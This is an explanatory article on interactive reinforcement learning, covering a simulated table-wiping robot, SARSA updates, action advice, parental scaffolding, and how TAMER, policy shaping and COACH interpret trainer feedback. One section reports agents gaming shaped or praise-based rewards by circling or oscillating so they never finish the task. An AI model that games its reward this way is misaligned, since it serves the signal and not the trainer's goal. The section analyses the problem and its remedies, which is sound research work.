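# Interactive reinforcement learning with parent-like trainers and audio-visual feedback

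## How a trainer takes part in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a robot or computer program learns a task by trial and error. The learner, or agent, tries an action, receives a number as reward or punishment, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer takes part during this process by judging what the agent has done or advising it what to do next. Broekens (2011), in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, lists the term as a synonym for robot learning from feedback that a human gives while the robot learns. Papers in the field often shorten it to IRL, which elsewhere usually stands for inverse reinforcement learning, a different method that infers a goal from behaviour.

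The main reason to use a trainer is that an agent learns slowly on its own. An agent without help starts by acting more or less at random, and most random sequences of actions accomplish nothing. A parent-like trainer shortens this stage by helping at selected moments, as a caregiver helps an infant, and letting the agent act alone in between. The trainer may help through speech, gestures or facial expressions, which people can use without knowing how to program.

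### A robot wiping a table

In the doctoral thesis *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz (2017) gave a simulated robot the task of wiping a table with one arm. The task involves a sponge, a goblet, and three locations: the left half of the table, the right half, and a home position where the arm starts and the sponge belongs. The goblet starts on one half of the table, so the robot must move it to wipe both halves. The robot must finish with the sponge back at the home position and its hand empty.

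A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of what the hand is holding, where the hand is, where the goblet is, and which halves are clean. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and this robot has seven: go left, go right, go home, get, drop, clean, and abort, which resets the task. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot finishes or fails.

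If the goblet starts on the left, the shortest solution takes 15 actions. The robot gets the sponge, goes right, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge. It goes left, gets the goblet, goes right and drops it. Then it goes home, gets the sponge, goes left, cleans, goes home and drops the sponge again. If it moves the goblet first, it has to carry the goblet back later to wipe the other half, and the job takes 20 actions.

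The robot enters a failed state, from which it can no longer complete the task, if it wipes the half where the goblet stands, drops the sponge anywhere but home, or reaches for the goblet while holding the sponge. Cruz counts 53 states, excluding the failed ones.

The reward is 1 for finishing, −1 for entering a failed state and −0.01 for every other move, to discourage detours. A perfect episode earns 0.86, from fourteen moves at −0.01 and a last one at 1. Until that last move, a correct action earns the same −0.01 as a pointless one, which makes the task harder than it looks. *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of an earlier version with 46 states and no trainer. The robot needed more than 400 episodes of practice before it began to reach the end in even one run out of 100.

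### Learning from one step

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To improve its policy, the robot keeps a table of action values, Q(s, a). Each entry is an estimate of the future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. With 53 states and seven actions, the table has 371 entries.

Cruz multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, so distant rewards count for less. When the robot is about to make the first of its 15 moves, the final reward of 1 is worth only about 0.23, or about 0.15 after subtracting the penalties for the moves leading up to it.

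At the start Cruz fills the table with random numbers between 0 and 1, so the robot's first preferences mean nothing. After each step the robot corrects one entry by a rule called SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action the agent will take there, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, which is 0.3 in these experiments, sets how far each update moves the old estimate.

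Suppose the current entry is 0.2, the entry for the next state and action is 0.5, and the reward is −0.01. The new estimate is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.44, which is 0.24 more than the current entry. The robot raises the entry by three tenths of that difference, to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.272. Over many episodes, the reward for finishing spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the early moves that made it possible.

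A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value could miss better ones. Cruz therefore uses epsilon-greedy choice. With probability ε = 0.1 the robot picks any of the seven actions at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value. But when it picks at random, it is as likely to try smashing the goblet as to try something useful.

### Where a trainer can enter

The loop has two openings for a trainer, the reward and the choice of action.

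In evaluative feedback, the trainer's judgment of an action becomes part of the reward. For example, the robot wipes the right half, the trainer says "good", and the program turns the word into a number and adds it to the reward. If the trainer's approval were worth 0.5 in the example above, the new Q would be 0.422 instead of 0.272. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) noted that several earlier systems had let a person control the reward signal, and set out to test whether reward from a person is compatible with the ordinary kind. People may mean various things by "good", and adding it to the reward is only one way to interpret it.

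In action advice, the trainer names the robot's next action before the robot takes it. Naming one of seven actions gives up to 2.8 bits of information, while judging an action good or bad gives at most one. Advice can also prevent a failure, whereas a judgment on the move that broke the goblet comes too late for that episode. However, the trainer has to know what the robot should do next, and the robot has to tell seven commands apart.

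Cruz and colleagues also chose advice because people giving rewards sometimes mix in comments on earlier behaviour and hopes for what comes next. Cruz and colleagues call their method policy shaping, but other researchers reserve that term for treating feedback as evidence about which action is right.

A trainer can also take control when the robot goes wrong, grasping its arm or using a joystick to carry out the next part of the task. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, count physical interventions and remote control among the ways to give a correction, which shows the robot an acceptable action in a situation it has just mishandled. The robot can learn from both the trainer's actions and the timing of the takeover, because a trainer who takes over probably disliked what came just before.

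### One advised step in full

Suppose the goblet is on the left and the robot, at the home location, has just picked up the sponge. It receives a reward of −0.01 and observes its new state. It then chooses its next action itself, using an epsilon-greedy rule. Because its Q-table is still inaccurate, it selects "go left", which has a Q-value of 0.5.

At this point the program draws a random number to decide whether the trainer gives advice. The probability of feedback, L, is the chance of advice at any step. Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) set it to 0.3 in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The robot follows its own choice in the other 70 percent of steps, so with ε at 0.1, random exploration falls from 10 percent of all steps to 7 percent.

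This time the trainer advises "go right", which replaces the robot's own choice, "go left". The program then performs the SARSA update for picking up the sponge, with "go right" as the next action a′. If the robot's entry for "go right" is 0.1 and the old entry for picking up the sponge was 0.2, the new one is 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.164. Without the advice, it would have been 0.272.

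Good advice has thus lowered the value of the step before it, which seems odd. This happens because the robot still rates "go right" by its own poor estimate, and the update doesn't take the trainer's recommendation into account. The robot corrects that estimate through experience. It goes right, receives the usual penalty of 0.01, and is then over a dirty, empty half of the table with a sponge in its hand. Only one of its seven actions there (drop) leads straight to a failed state, whereas three (get, drop and clean) would have done so if it had gone left, to the goblet. As the robot continues from the right side, its entry for "go right" comes to reflect what that move leads to. Once that entry is the highest for the state, the robot goes right without a trainer.

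Advice changes what the robot experiences but not how it is rewarded. The robot gets no reward for following advice, and if the advice is bad, it receives the same penalties as if it had chosen the action itself. This limits the damage a poor trainer can do, because the environment still rewards actions correctly, but the robot learns little about the good actions while it follows bad advice.

When advice affects learning depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, updates each entry with the highest Q available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. If 0.5 was the highest entry in that state, Q-learning would have produced 0.272 with or without the trainer. The advice would still have sent the robot to the right, but it would have affected learning only from that move on.

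### Parent-like trainers and scaffolding

Cruz describes this kind of teaching as parental scaffolding, a term from developmental psychology. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid that was at first too difficult for them. They defined scaffolding as help that lets a novice reach a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts" (quoted in Pea, 2004, *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*). The tutor handles the parts that are still too hard while the child concentrates on the rest.

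The support is temporary. Pea, who worked in Bruner's laboratory in the 1970s, remarks that it would seem strange for a parent to keep structuring a task after the child could manage it alone. According to Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, the tutor's aim was for the child to understand how to build a pyramid, rather than just to have a finished one, so the tutor expected to be needed less each time. Many later writers credit the idea to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about the gap between what children can do alone and what they can do with help. But Wood and colleagues did not explicitly refer to Vygotsky, and Stone dates the first explicit link to 1979.

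Action advice copies only a part of this. Wood and colleagues listed six things a tutor does:

- winning the child's interest
- simplifying the task
- keeping the goal in view
- pointing out the features that matter
- containing frustration
- demonstrating a good solution

A trainer who calls out "go right" simplifies one choice and demonstrates one step of a solution. Wood and colleagues also assumed that the child partly understands the goal from the start, whereas a robot that starts with a table of random numbers has no understanding of it.

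Human tutors also adjust their help to the learner. Stone describes a 1978 experiment in which Wood and two other researchers taught a block puzzle to 32 three-year-olds in four groups. In one group, the tutor adjusted how explicit each piece of help was, depending on how the child had managed with the last one. Those children did better than the others when they later worked alone, but nobody had measured their skill beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. A trainer that gives advice on a random 30 percent of steps doesn't adjust to the learner in this way. Cruz and colleagues also tried making advice less frequent as training went on. This imitates how parents withdraw their help, but it follows a schedule rather than the learner's progress.

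A parent-like trainer can be another program. Cruz let one simulated robot learn the table task alone, then used it to train a second. To give good advice, the trainer looks up the current state in its own table of learned values and recommends the action with the highest value. An experimenter can repeat these lessons hundreds of times and set exactly how often the trainer gives advice and how often that advice is wrong, which a human teacher would not tolerate.

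### Live teaching and stored preferences

Baraka and colleagues set four minimal conditions for what they call human-interactive robot learning. At least one robot must interact with at least one human, and the robot must get better at a task because of the interaction. The human's actions must influence the robot's behaviour, and the robot's actions must influence the human's input. The conditions allow any learning algorithm, so interactive reinforcement learning with a live human trainer is one branch of the field. One program teaching another doesn't meet the first condition, and learning from recordings of a person's commands doesn't meet the last, because the speaker can't react to what the robot does.

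The last condition also separates live teaching from the usual way of training language models on human preferences. In that method, a model writes several answers to a question, and people compare the finished answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers typically train a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Human judgement shapes the result in both cases, and the learning rules can be similar. But the people who compare answers needn't be present when the language model learns from their choices. They can't stop it halfway through a mistake or suggest its next step, and the time they take over a comparison doesn't affect the training. A trainer who calls out to a moving robot has to judge the action correctly and speak soon enough for the robot to connect the words with it.

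Robotics has been moving towards stored data as well. Baraka and colleagues complain that enthusiasm for massive datasets favours having people demonstrate and robots then learn in isolation, and they fear this will push interactive teaching aside. They think robots will always need some adjustment after leaving the laboratory, because they will meet unforeseen situations and owners with their own habits. They wrote that, as of early 2025, there was still no robot that ordinary users could teach as naturally as they would train a pet, a child or a junior colleague.

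## Formal accounts of what a trainer's signal means

When a trainer says "good" or "bad", the learning program needs a rule for turning the word into a change in behaviour. Researchers have treated the word as a reward to collect, a judgement to predict, evidence about which action is right, or a comparison of the action with the learner's usual behaviour. Each interpretation uses different mathematics and makes a different assumption about people, and the same "good" can strengthen a habit under one rule and weaken it under another.

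### Feedback as reward

Adding a trainer's "good" or "bad" to the task's reward relies on the assumption that people give feedback the way an engineer designs a reward, so that the behaviour they want earns the largest total over time. A trainer who praises progress can easily violate that assumption.

Suppose a robot is near the end of a task and only two positions matter, A and B. A step forward from A leads to B. A step forward from B finishes the task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The trainer says "good", worth 1, when the robot steps from A to B, and a milder "no", worth −0.5, when it steps back from B to A. The trainer says nothing when the robot finishes the task.

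A robot that starts at A and steps back and forth for ever collects rewards of 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and so on. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Cruz used, the first round is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each later round starts two steps after the one before and so counts for 0.81 as much, which makes the total 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9. At B, finishing earns 1, while turning back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.9, or about 2.1. A robot that maximises reward will therefore learn never to finish, although the trainer praised only steps towards the goal and criticised every step away from it.

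Harsher criticism would remove the problem. In this example, turning back at B no longer increases the agent's return once the penalty for the step back exceeds 0.71. But the trainer would have to know that figure, which depends on the discount factor and the reward for finishing.

The best-known case of such a loop involved a programmed reward and no human trainer. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) had the same problem in *Policy Shaping* when they added an artificial trainer's feedback to the reward in two small video games. In Frogger, where the agent must cross a road, they had to limit each piece of feedback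 to 1 point, compared with 500 for winning, because larger values could cause endless loops. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came close enough to drive it away.

Human trainers make loops more likely because they tend to give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. If most steps earn some praise, finishing the task ends the praise, so a robot that values future reward collects more by avoiding the goal. Knox and Stone separate the learning objective, what the algorithm maximises, from the task objective, what the trainer wants. A robot that keeps circling without reaching the goal may still do well on the learning objective.

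They also noticed that earlier researchers had largely avoided the problem without identifying it. When a program supplies the reward, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. When people supplied the reward, most projects used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away still shrank to about 13 percent of its value. Heavy discounting helps because the later rounds of a loop then add almost nothing to the total reward. With the numbers above, finishing becomes the better choice at B once the discount factor falls below about 0.82.

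Another remedy is to let the task continue after the goal. The program can put the robot back at A each time it finishes, and the robot can count what happens next as a consequence of finishing. A robot that keeps finishing then receives 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.9 for circling. Knox and Stone found that people could train far-sighted agents successfully in simple tasks of this kind. But the problem returned when the agent updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, as an agent in a large task probably has to.

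### Rewards that cannot create a loop

There is a way to add reward without changing which behaviour is best. It starts with a potential, a number Φ(s) for each state that expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra reward of this form, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

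In the example, let the potential be −1 at A and 0 at B and at the end of the task. A step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, the same praise as before. But the step back earns 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9, instead of −0.5. Starting from A, circling is now worth 1 and going straight to the finish is worth 1.9. Without any extra reward, they would be worth 0 and 0.9. Shaping has raised both by 1, so finishing is still worth 0.9 more than circling.

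The proof rests on a cancellation. On each step the robot gains the discounted potential of the state it enters, and on the following step it loses the potential of that same state as it leaves. When all the extra rewards along a route of T steps are discounted and added up, everything cancels except the two ends:

γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, the total depends only on where the robot started, so the robot earns the same total whichever route it takes. It may still earn positive amounts on single steps around a loop, as it does from A to B.

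Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this means that no other form of extra reward is safe in every possible environment. Other forms can be harmless in a particular task, although people sometimes take the result to mean that they always do harm. For example, a penalty of 0.8 for stepping back doesn't fit the potentials above, but it still leaves finishing as the better choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To use such a result, though, a trainer would need to know a good deal about the task's rewards and where each action leads.

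Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a robot that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The two robots also behave identically under common rules for choosing actions, including the epsilon-greedy rule used by the table-wiping robot. A trainer who kept praise safe by making it potential-based would therefore help the robot only as much as someone who gave it better Q-values before training began.

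Human praise normally doesn't meet the condition, for several reasons:

- The amounts have to balance. A trainer who gives 1 for a step forward must take back 0.9 when the robot undoes it, and must pay 0.1 each time the robot stands still at A.
- The potential depends on the state, while "good" usually refers to the action. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, they must earn the same amount, however clumsy one of them looked.
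- Silence counts as a reward of zero. A trainer who looks away while the robot steps back has upset the balance, and so has one who says "good" by mistake.

A trainer's changing standards need not be a further obstacle. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change during learning, provided the reward for each step combines the old potential of the state the robot leaves with the new potential of the state it enters. However, people don't keep track of these potentials while calling out to a robot.

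In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed having a program learn a potential function from whatever advice a trainer gave, which they believed would preserve the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the optimal policy, and that correcting this fault removed much of the benefit in their tests. Bahrpeyma cites the error as a reason to check such guarantees carefully. Behboudian's group then left the reward unchanged and used advice only to influence the choice of actions, reducing that influence to zero over time. Action advice in the table-wiping task also leaves the reward unchanged, so it preserves the optimal policy in the same way.

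### Feedback as a judgement to predict

A program can also treat a trainer's reactions as data about the trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer will judge action a in state s, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER does not use the task's own reward.

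When the trainer gives feedback h, the program compares it with the prediction and moves the prediction part of the way towards it. If the predictions are stored in a table, the rule is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

Suppose the wiping robot has the sponge in its hand and the goblet is on the left. Its prediction for "go right" is 0.1, and the trainer says "good", worth 1. With a learning rate α of 0.3, the new prediction is 0.1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.37. Unlike the SARSA rule, this rule doesn't include the estimated value of the robot's next action. If the trainer says nothing, the program doesn't update the prediction, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left, satisfied with the result.

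Knox and Stone used a model that predicts the trainer's feedback from features of the state and action, so praise in one situation also affects similar ones. The predictions needn't be accurate as long as they put the actions in the right order. Knox and Stone also didn't need to add random exploration in their tests. If the robot keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps criticising it until the predicted feedback for that action falls below that for another, which the robot then tries.

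TAMER removes the incentive to circle between A and B by looking only one step ahead, which in reinforcement learning terms is a discount factor of zero. Suppose the trainer now also says "good" at the finish. At B the robot compares a predicted 1 for finishing with a predicted −0.5 for stepping back, and it finishes. Its choice doesn't depend on the praise it could collect later at A. The robot can still circle if the trainer rates stepping back above finishing, but not merely because small amounts of praise add up.

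A robot trained with TAMER doesn't consider the future, so it can act sensibly only if its trainer does. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, state the two assumptions about trainers on which TAMER relies. The first is that trainers consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it, so their feedback is a complete judgement of the action. The second is that they judge recent behaviour, with no more delay than it takes to form and express the judgement. On these assumptions, "good" for carrying the sponge to the right already reflects that the goblet is on the left. The program doesn't have to work out which of the last 15 actions led to success. It only has to match each judgement to the last moment or two of behaviour, which TAMER does with a model of human reaction times.

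The drawback is that the trainer has to teach actions rather than just outcomes. If the trainer waits until both halves of the table are clean and then says "good", TAMER learns only that people approve of dropping the sponge at the home position. SARSA would gradually pass a final reward back to the earlier moves. With TAMER, the trainer must get the correct action to the top of the ranking at each of the 15 steps, except where the model generalises from one state to another. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that trainers could do less with an algorithm that looked further ahead, because they could mark a goal or a failure and let the robot work out which actions lead to it.

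The robot also cannot improve on its trainer. A trainer who hasn't noticed the 15-action solution will praise the steps of the 20-action one. An agent that received the task's reward could eventually discover the shorter solution by itself, but TAMER discards that reward. Knox and Stone designed it this way so that people could teach whatever behaviour they preferred, including in tasks where nobody has written a reward function.

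### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith and colleagues interpreted feedback as a label. After an action, the trainer says "right" or "wrong", meaning that the action was or wasn't the best one in that state. Because the labels may be mistaken, the program uses them as evidence to calculate the probability that the action is right. Their approach is called policy shaping, and their algorithm is called Advise.

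The calculation uses the consistency of feedback, C, which is the chance that any one label is correct. Suppose that, before any feedback, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, each "right" label has probability C and each "wrong" label has probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities are swapped. Every "right" label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the action by C / (1 − C), and every "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Opposite labels cancel, which leaves only the difference d, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones:

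probability that the action is right = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C at 0.8, each label changes the odds by a factor of four. After three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, d is 3 and the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. If the trainer then calls the same action wrong, d falls to 2, the odds to 16 to 1, and the probability to 0.941, so the program treats the contradicting label as a probable mistake. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones would also give 0.985, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two counts.

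If C is 0.5, the trainer's labels are no more accurate than coin tosses. The formula gives 0.5 for every value of d, so the robot learns nothing from the labels, no matter how many it receives. If C is below 0.5, the labels are informative but inverted, so "right" is evidence that the action is wrong.

Labels that are only slightly better than chance are useful in principle, but many are needed. At C = 0.55, "right" labels must outnumber "wrong" ones by 21 before the probability reaches 0.985. The lead grows by only 0.1 per label on average, so this takes about 210 labels. At C = 0.8, a lead of 3 is enough, and the lead grows by 0.6 per label on average, so this takes about five labels.

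The formula applies to one action at a time. Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state, so evidence for one action counts against the rest. Each action then has a weight of (C / (1 − C))^d, where d is the value for that action, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose the wiping robot's trainer has given "go right" three "right" labels, given "go left" one "wrong" label, and never commented on the other five actions. With C at 0.8, the weights are 64 for "go right", 0.25 for "go left" and 1 for each of the others. "Go right" therefore has a probability of 64 / 69.25, or about 92 percent.

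The robot also learns from the task's reward. It uses a version of Q-learning that tracks the uncertainty in each Q-value and uses it to estimate the probability that each action is best. To combine the two sources, Griffith and colleagues multiply their probabilities for each action and rescale the products to add up to one.

Suppose the robot has only two actions, and its experience so far gives "go left" a probability of 0.7 and "go right" 0.3. After one "right" label for "go right", the feedback probabilities are 0.8 for "go right" and 0.2 for "go left". The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the robot now goes right with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent. A second "right" label raises this to 87 percent. Strong experience can outweigh the trainer's feedback. If experience gives "go left" a probability of 0.99, even three labels in favour of going right raise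 the probability of going right only to 39 percent. Where the trainer has given no feedback, the feedback probabilities are equal and the robot's own policy is unchanged.

Because this approach never converts labels into rewards, it doesn't have to weigh praise against task reward, but it does need an estimate of C. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate with an artificial trainer that commented on half of the actions and was correct 80 percent of the time. When they set the estimate to 0.55 instead of 0.8, the agent learned barely faster than one without a trainer. At 0.55, three "right" labels yield a probability of only 0.65 that the action is right, although the trainer's accuracy justifies 0.985.

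When Griffith and colleagues set the estimate of C, the trainer's consistency, to 1.0, the agent learned faster than with the true value. That result was specific to those two games and that trainer. An agent that treats every label as certain can settle on a bad action after one mistake, and they warn of this especially where feedback is so rare that a correction may never come. They recommend the closest estimate that isn't below the true value. That advice is hard to follow with a new user, whose consistency nobody has measured, and they left estimating C during training for later work.

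Policy shaping assumes that the person knows the right answer and that errors arise in communication with the robot, for instance when it mishears a word. It also treats errors as independent. A trainer who misunderstands the task and repeats the same error violates both assumptions. After three sincere but mistaken "right" labels, the program assigns a bad action a 98.5 percent probability of being right, and more such labels raise that probability. The method also assumes that each label refers to the action just performed.

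Counting labels for every state works in small games, where the agent keeps returning to the same situations, but a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the count with a neural network that generalises from labelled situations to new ones. The network models whether an action is right as a hidden variable and the trainer's labels as noisy evidence of it.

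### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

In the accounts so far, what an action deserves doesn't depend on how good the learner is. People often judge improvement instead. A parent who applauds a toddler for three unsteady steps won't applaud the same steps a year later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that trainers treat artificial learners in this way too, and they ran an experiment with human trainers to support the claim. They model feedback with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

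A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the learner takes each action there. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the learner's usual behaviour in that state and negative when it is worse.

In the table-wiping task, suppose the robot usually picks up the sponge first and then breaks the goblet, so its expected return at the start is about −0.5. It then tries moving the goblet first and wipes the table in 20 actions. With Cruz's rewards and discounting, that solution is worth about 0.05 at the start, so its first move has an advantage of 0.55 and deserves praise. Later the robot masters the 15-action solution, which is worth about 0.15. The first move of the 20-action solution now has an advantage of −0.1 and deserves mild criticism, although the task has not changed.

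Praise for the best action also fades as the robot adopts it. Once the robot always takes that action, V(s) equals the action's Q-value, so the advantage is zero. A trainer who gives feedback this way can gradually stop commenting without announcing that training is over. The size of the advantage also shows which changes in behavior matter most.

With such feedback, an ordinary reinforcement learner would lower an action's value when the praise for it stopped, even though the robot had got it right. TAMER can make a similar mistake. Suppose that enthusiastic early praise has raised its prediction for staying still to 4, while its prediction for moving forward is 3.5. The trainer then approves of staying with a single "good", worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, this praise lowers the prediction for staying to 3.1, so the robot moves forward the next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced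 this kind of unlearning on a real robot.

Their own algorithm, COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, adapts a standard design with two parts. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates the value of each state and, after every step, computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), the amount by which the step went better or worse than expected. If the critic's values are correct, this amount equals the advantage on average. In COACH the trainer takes the critic's place, and the program uses the trainer's feedback f directly to change the policy:

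Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The term π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the numbers to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the numbers in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the trainer seeing common actions more often than rare ones.

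Suppose the robot keeps a preference score for each of two actions, converts the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and currently goes right 30 percent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.5, one "good" worth 1 for going right raises that probability to 46 percent, and one "bad" worth −1 lowers it to 18 percent. If the robot already went right 90 percent of the time, the same "good" would raise the probability only to 91 percent. Any praise for an action makes it more likely, so faint praise can't cause the unlearning that occurs in TAMER.

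COACH can also credit one signal to a whole chain of actions. It keeps an eligibility trace, which is a running sum of recent policy gradients, each divided by the probability of the action taken. Older contributions are multiplied by a factor λ at every step, so they fade over time. Feedback then changes the policy in the direction of the trace. MacGlashan and colleagues used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary feedback, which halves an action's share in about 14 steps. For a special large reward they used 0.9999, which halves it in nearly 7,000 steps. This lets the trainer reward an outcome, which TAMER doesn't allow.

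The convergence proof relies on an earlier theorem about how a policy's expected reward changes with θ. If f equals Q(s, a) on average, the COACH update moves θ up the slope of expected reward. Subtracting an amount that depends only on the state from f doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities always add up to one. V(s) depends only on the state, so feedback equal to the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), also works. The robot then converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different one might still be better.

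This assumption demands a lot of trainers. They have to judge how much an action changes the learner's long-run prospects and compare that with the learner's policy, which they cannot see directly. MacGlashan and colleagues say that exact feedback would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice trainers estimate its policy by watching it act.

The proof uses average feedback, so it still holds when the trainer makes some kinds of error. If the trainer comments on a random 30 percent of steps, the average feedback is 0.3 times the advantage, and the robot learns in the same direction but more slowly. If a random 20 percent of signals have the wrong sign, the average is 0.6 times the advantage, with the same effect. The proof doesn't cover a trainer who mostly comments on mistakes, or who gives the same "bad" for a short detour and a broken goblet, because that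 feedback isn't proportional to the advantage.

Bahrpeyma's 2026 review distinguishes this signal from ordinary reward. It uses the term "reward shaping" only for methods that add something to the task's reward, because the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies directly only to those. It classifies TAMER as reward replacement because predicted approval replaces the task's reward. It puts policy shaping and COACH in a separate class of methods that leave the reward unchanged and act on the choice of action or the policy update. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't carry over to any of the three. COACH has its own convergence result, but the review attributes no formal guarantee to policy shaping. Griffith and colleagues had argued only that enough feedback should eventually identify the right actions if C isn't 0.5.

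The review also discusses whether other adaptive learning methods are unstable because they treat signals about relative progress as if they were fixed rewards, but it does not reach a conclusion. Its evidence comes from a hand-picked set of papers rather than a systematic search.

### One contradiction, read four ways

Suppose a trainer says "good" the first three times the wiping robot moves towards the goblet at the start, and "bad" the fourth time. A program that treats feedback as reward adds the three bonuses and the penalty to its estimates of future reward, and the robot still tries to maximise the total. TAMER, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.3, predicts a judgement of 0.66 after the praise and 0.16 after the criticism. Policy shaping with C at 0.8 lowers the probability that the move is right from 0.985 to 0.941, so the robot's behaviour changes little. COACH immediately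 makes the move less likely, because it treats the criticism as a sign that the robot can now do better.

The trainer may have misspoken, adopted a stricter standard, or noticed that the robot has learned the shorter solution. If the trainer misspoke, policy shaping responds sensibly and COACH reacts too strongly. If the robot has improved, COACH is right and policy shaping gives too much weight to outdated praise. The four signals are the same in every case, so no proof about the algorithms can settle which response is correct. A proof can establish what a robot will learn if people mean a particular thing by "good" and "bad", but finding out what they mean requires observing them.

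## Experiments with artificial trainers: how often to advise and how reliable advice must be

To study how good a trainer has to be, researchers began with programs that had already learned the task. This let them vary one quality at a time, such as how often the advice was wrong. A person can't reliably give wrong advice exactly 20 percent of the time.

Three parameters control the advice: how often the trainer gives it (L), how often it is correct (C), and how often the learner follows it (O, or learner obedience). With L at 0.25, C at 0.8 and O at 1, the learner follows correct advice on 20 percent of steps and wrong advice on 5 percent, and chooses its own action on the other 75 percent.

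### Blocking the actions that ruin the task

In their 2016 study of the table-wiping robot, Cruz and colleagues first measured how well the robot learned alone. It went more than 400 episodes without a success, then improved slowly, and by episode 1,000 it succeeded in only about 35 percent of attempts. Its successful attempts took close to the minimum of 15 actions, so it had found the short route but seldom completed it. Part of the reason is that it never stopped exploring. A robot that chooses a random action on 10 percent of steps gets through 15 steps without one only about 21 percent of the time, and on this table a random action can easily break something.

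Cruz and colleagues then gave the robot a way to recognise ruinous actions before trying them. They started from the idea of an affordance, a term the psychologist James Gibson used for what an object lets someone do. A cup affords grasping and a sofa affords sitting. Roboticists had turned this into a prediction:

effect = f(object, action)

The formula gives the same answer whatever the robot is doing at the time. But a robot with a die in each hand can't pick up a cup, although the cup is as graspable as ever. A contextual affordance adds the robot's current state:

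effect = f(state, object, action)

In the wiping task, the action "clean" with the sponge in hand wipes the surface clean if the hand is over the empty half of the table, but breaks a goblet if it is over the other half.

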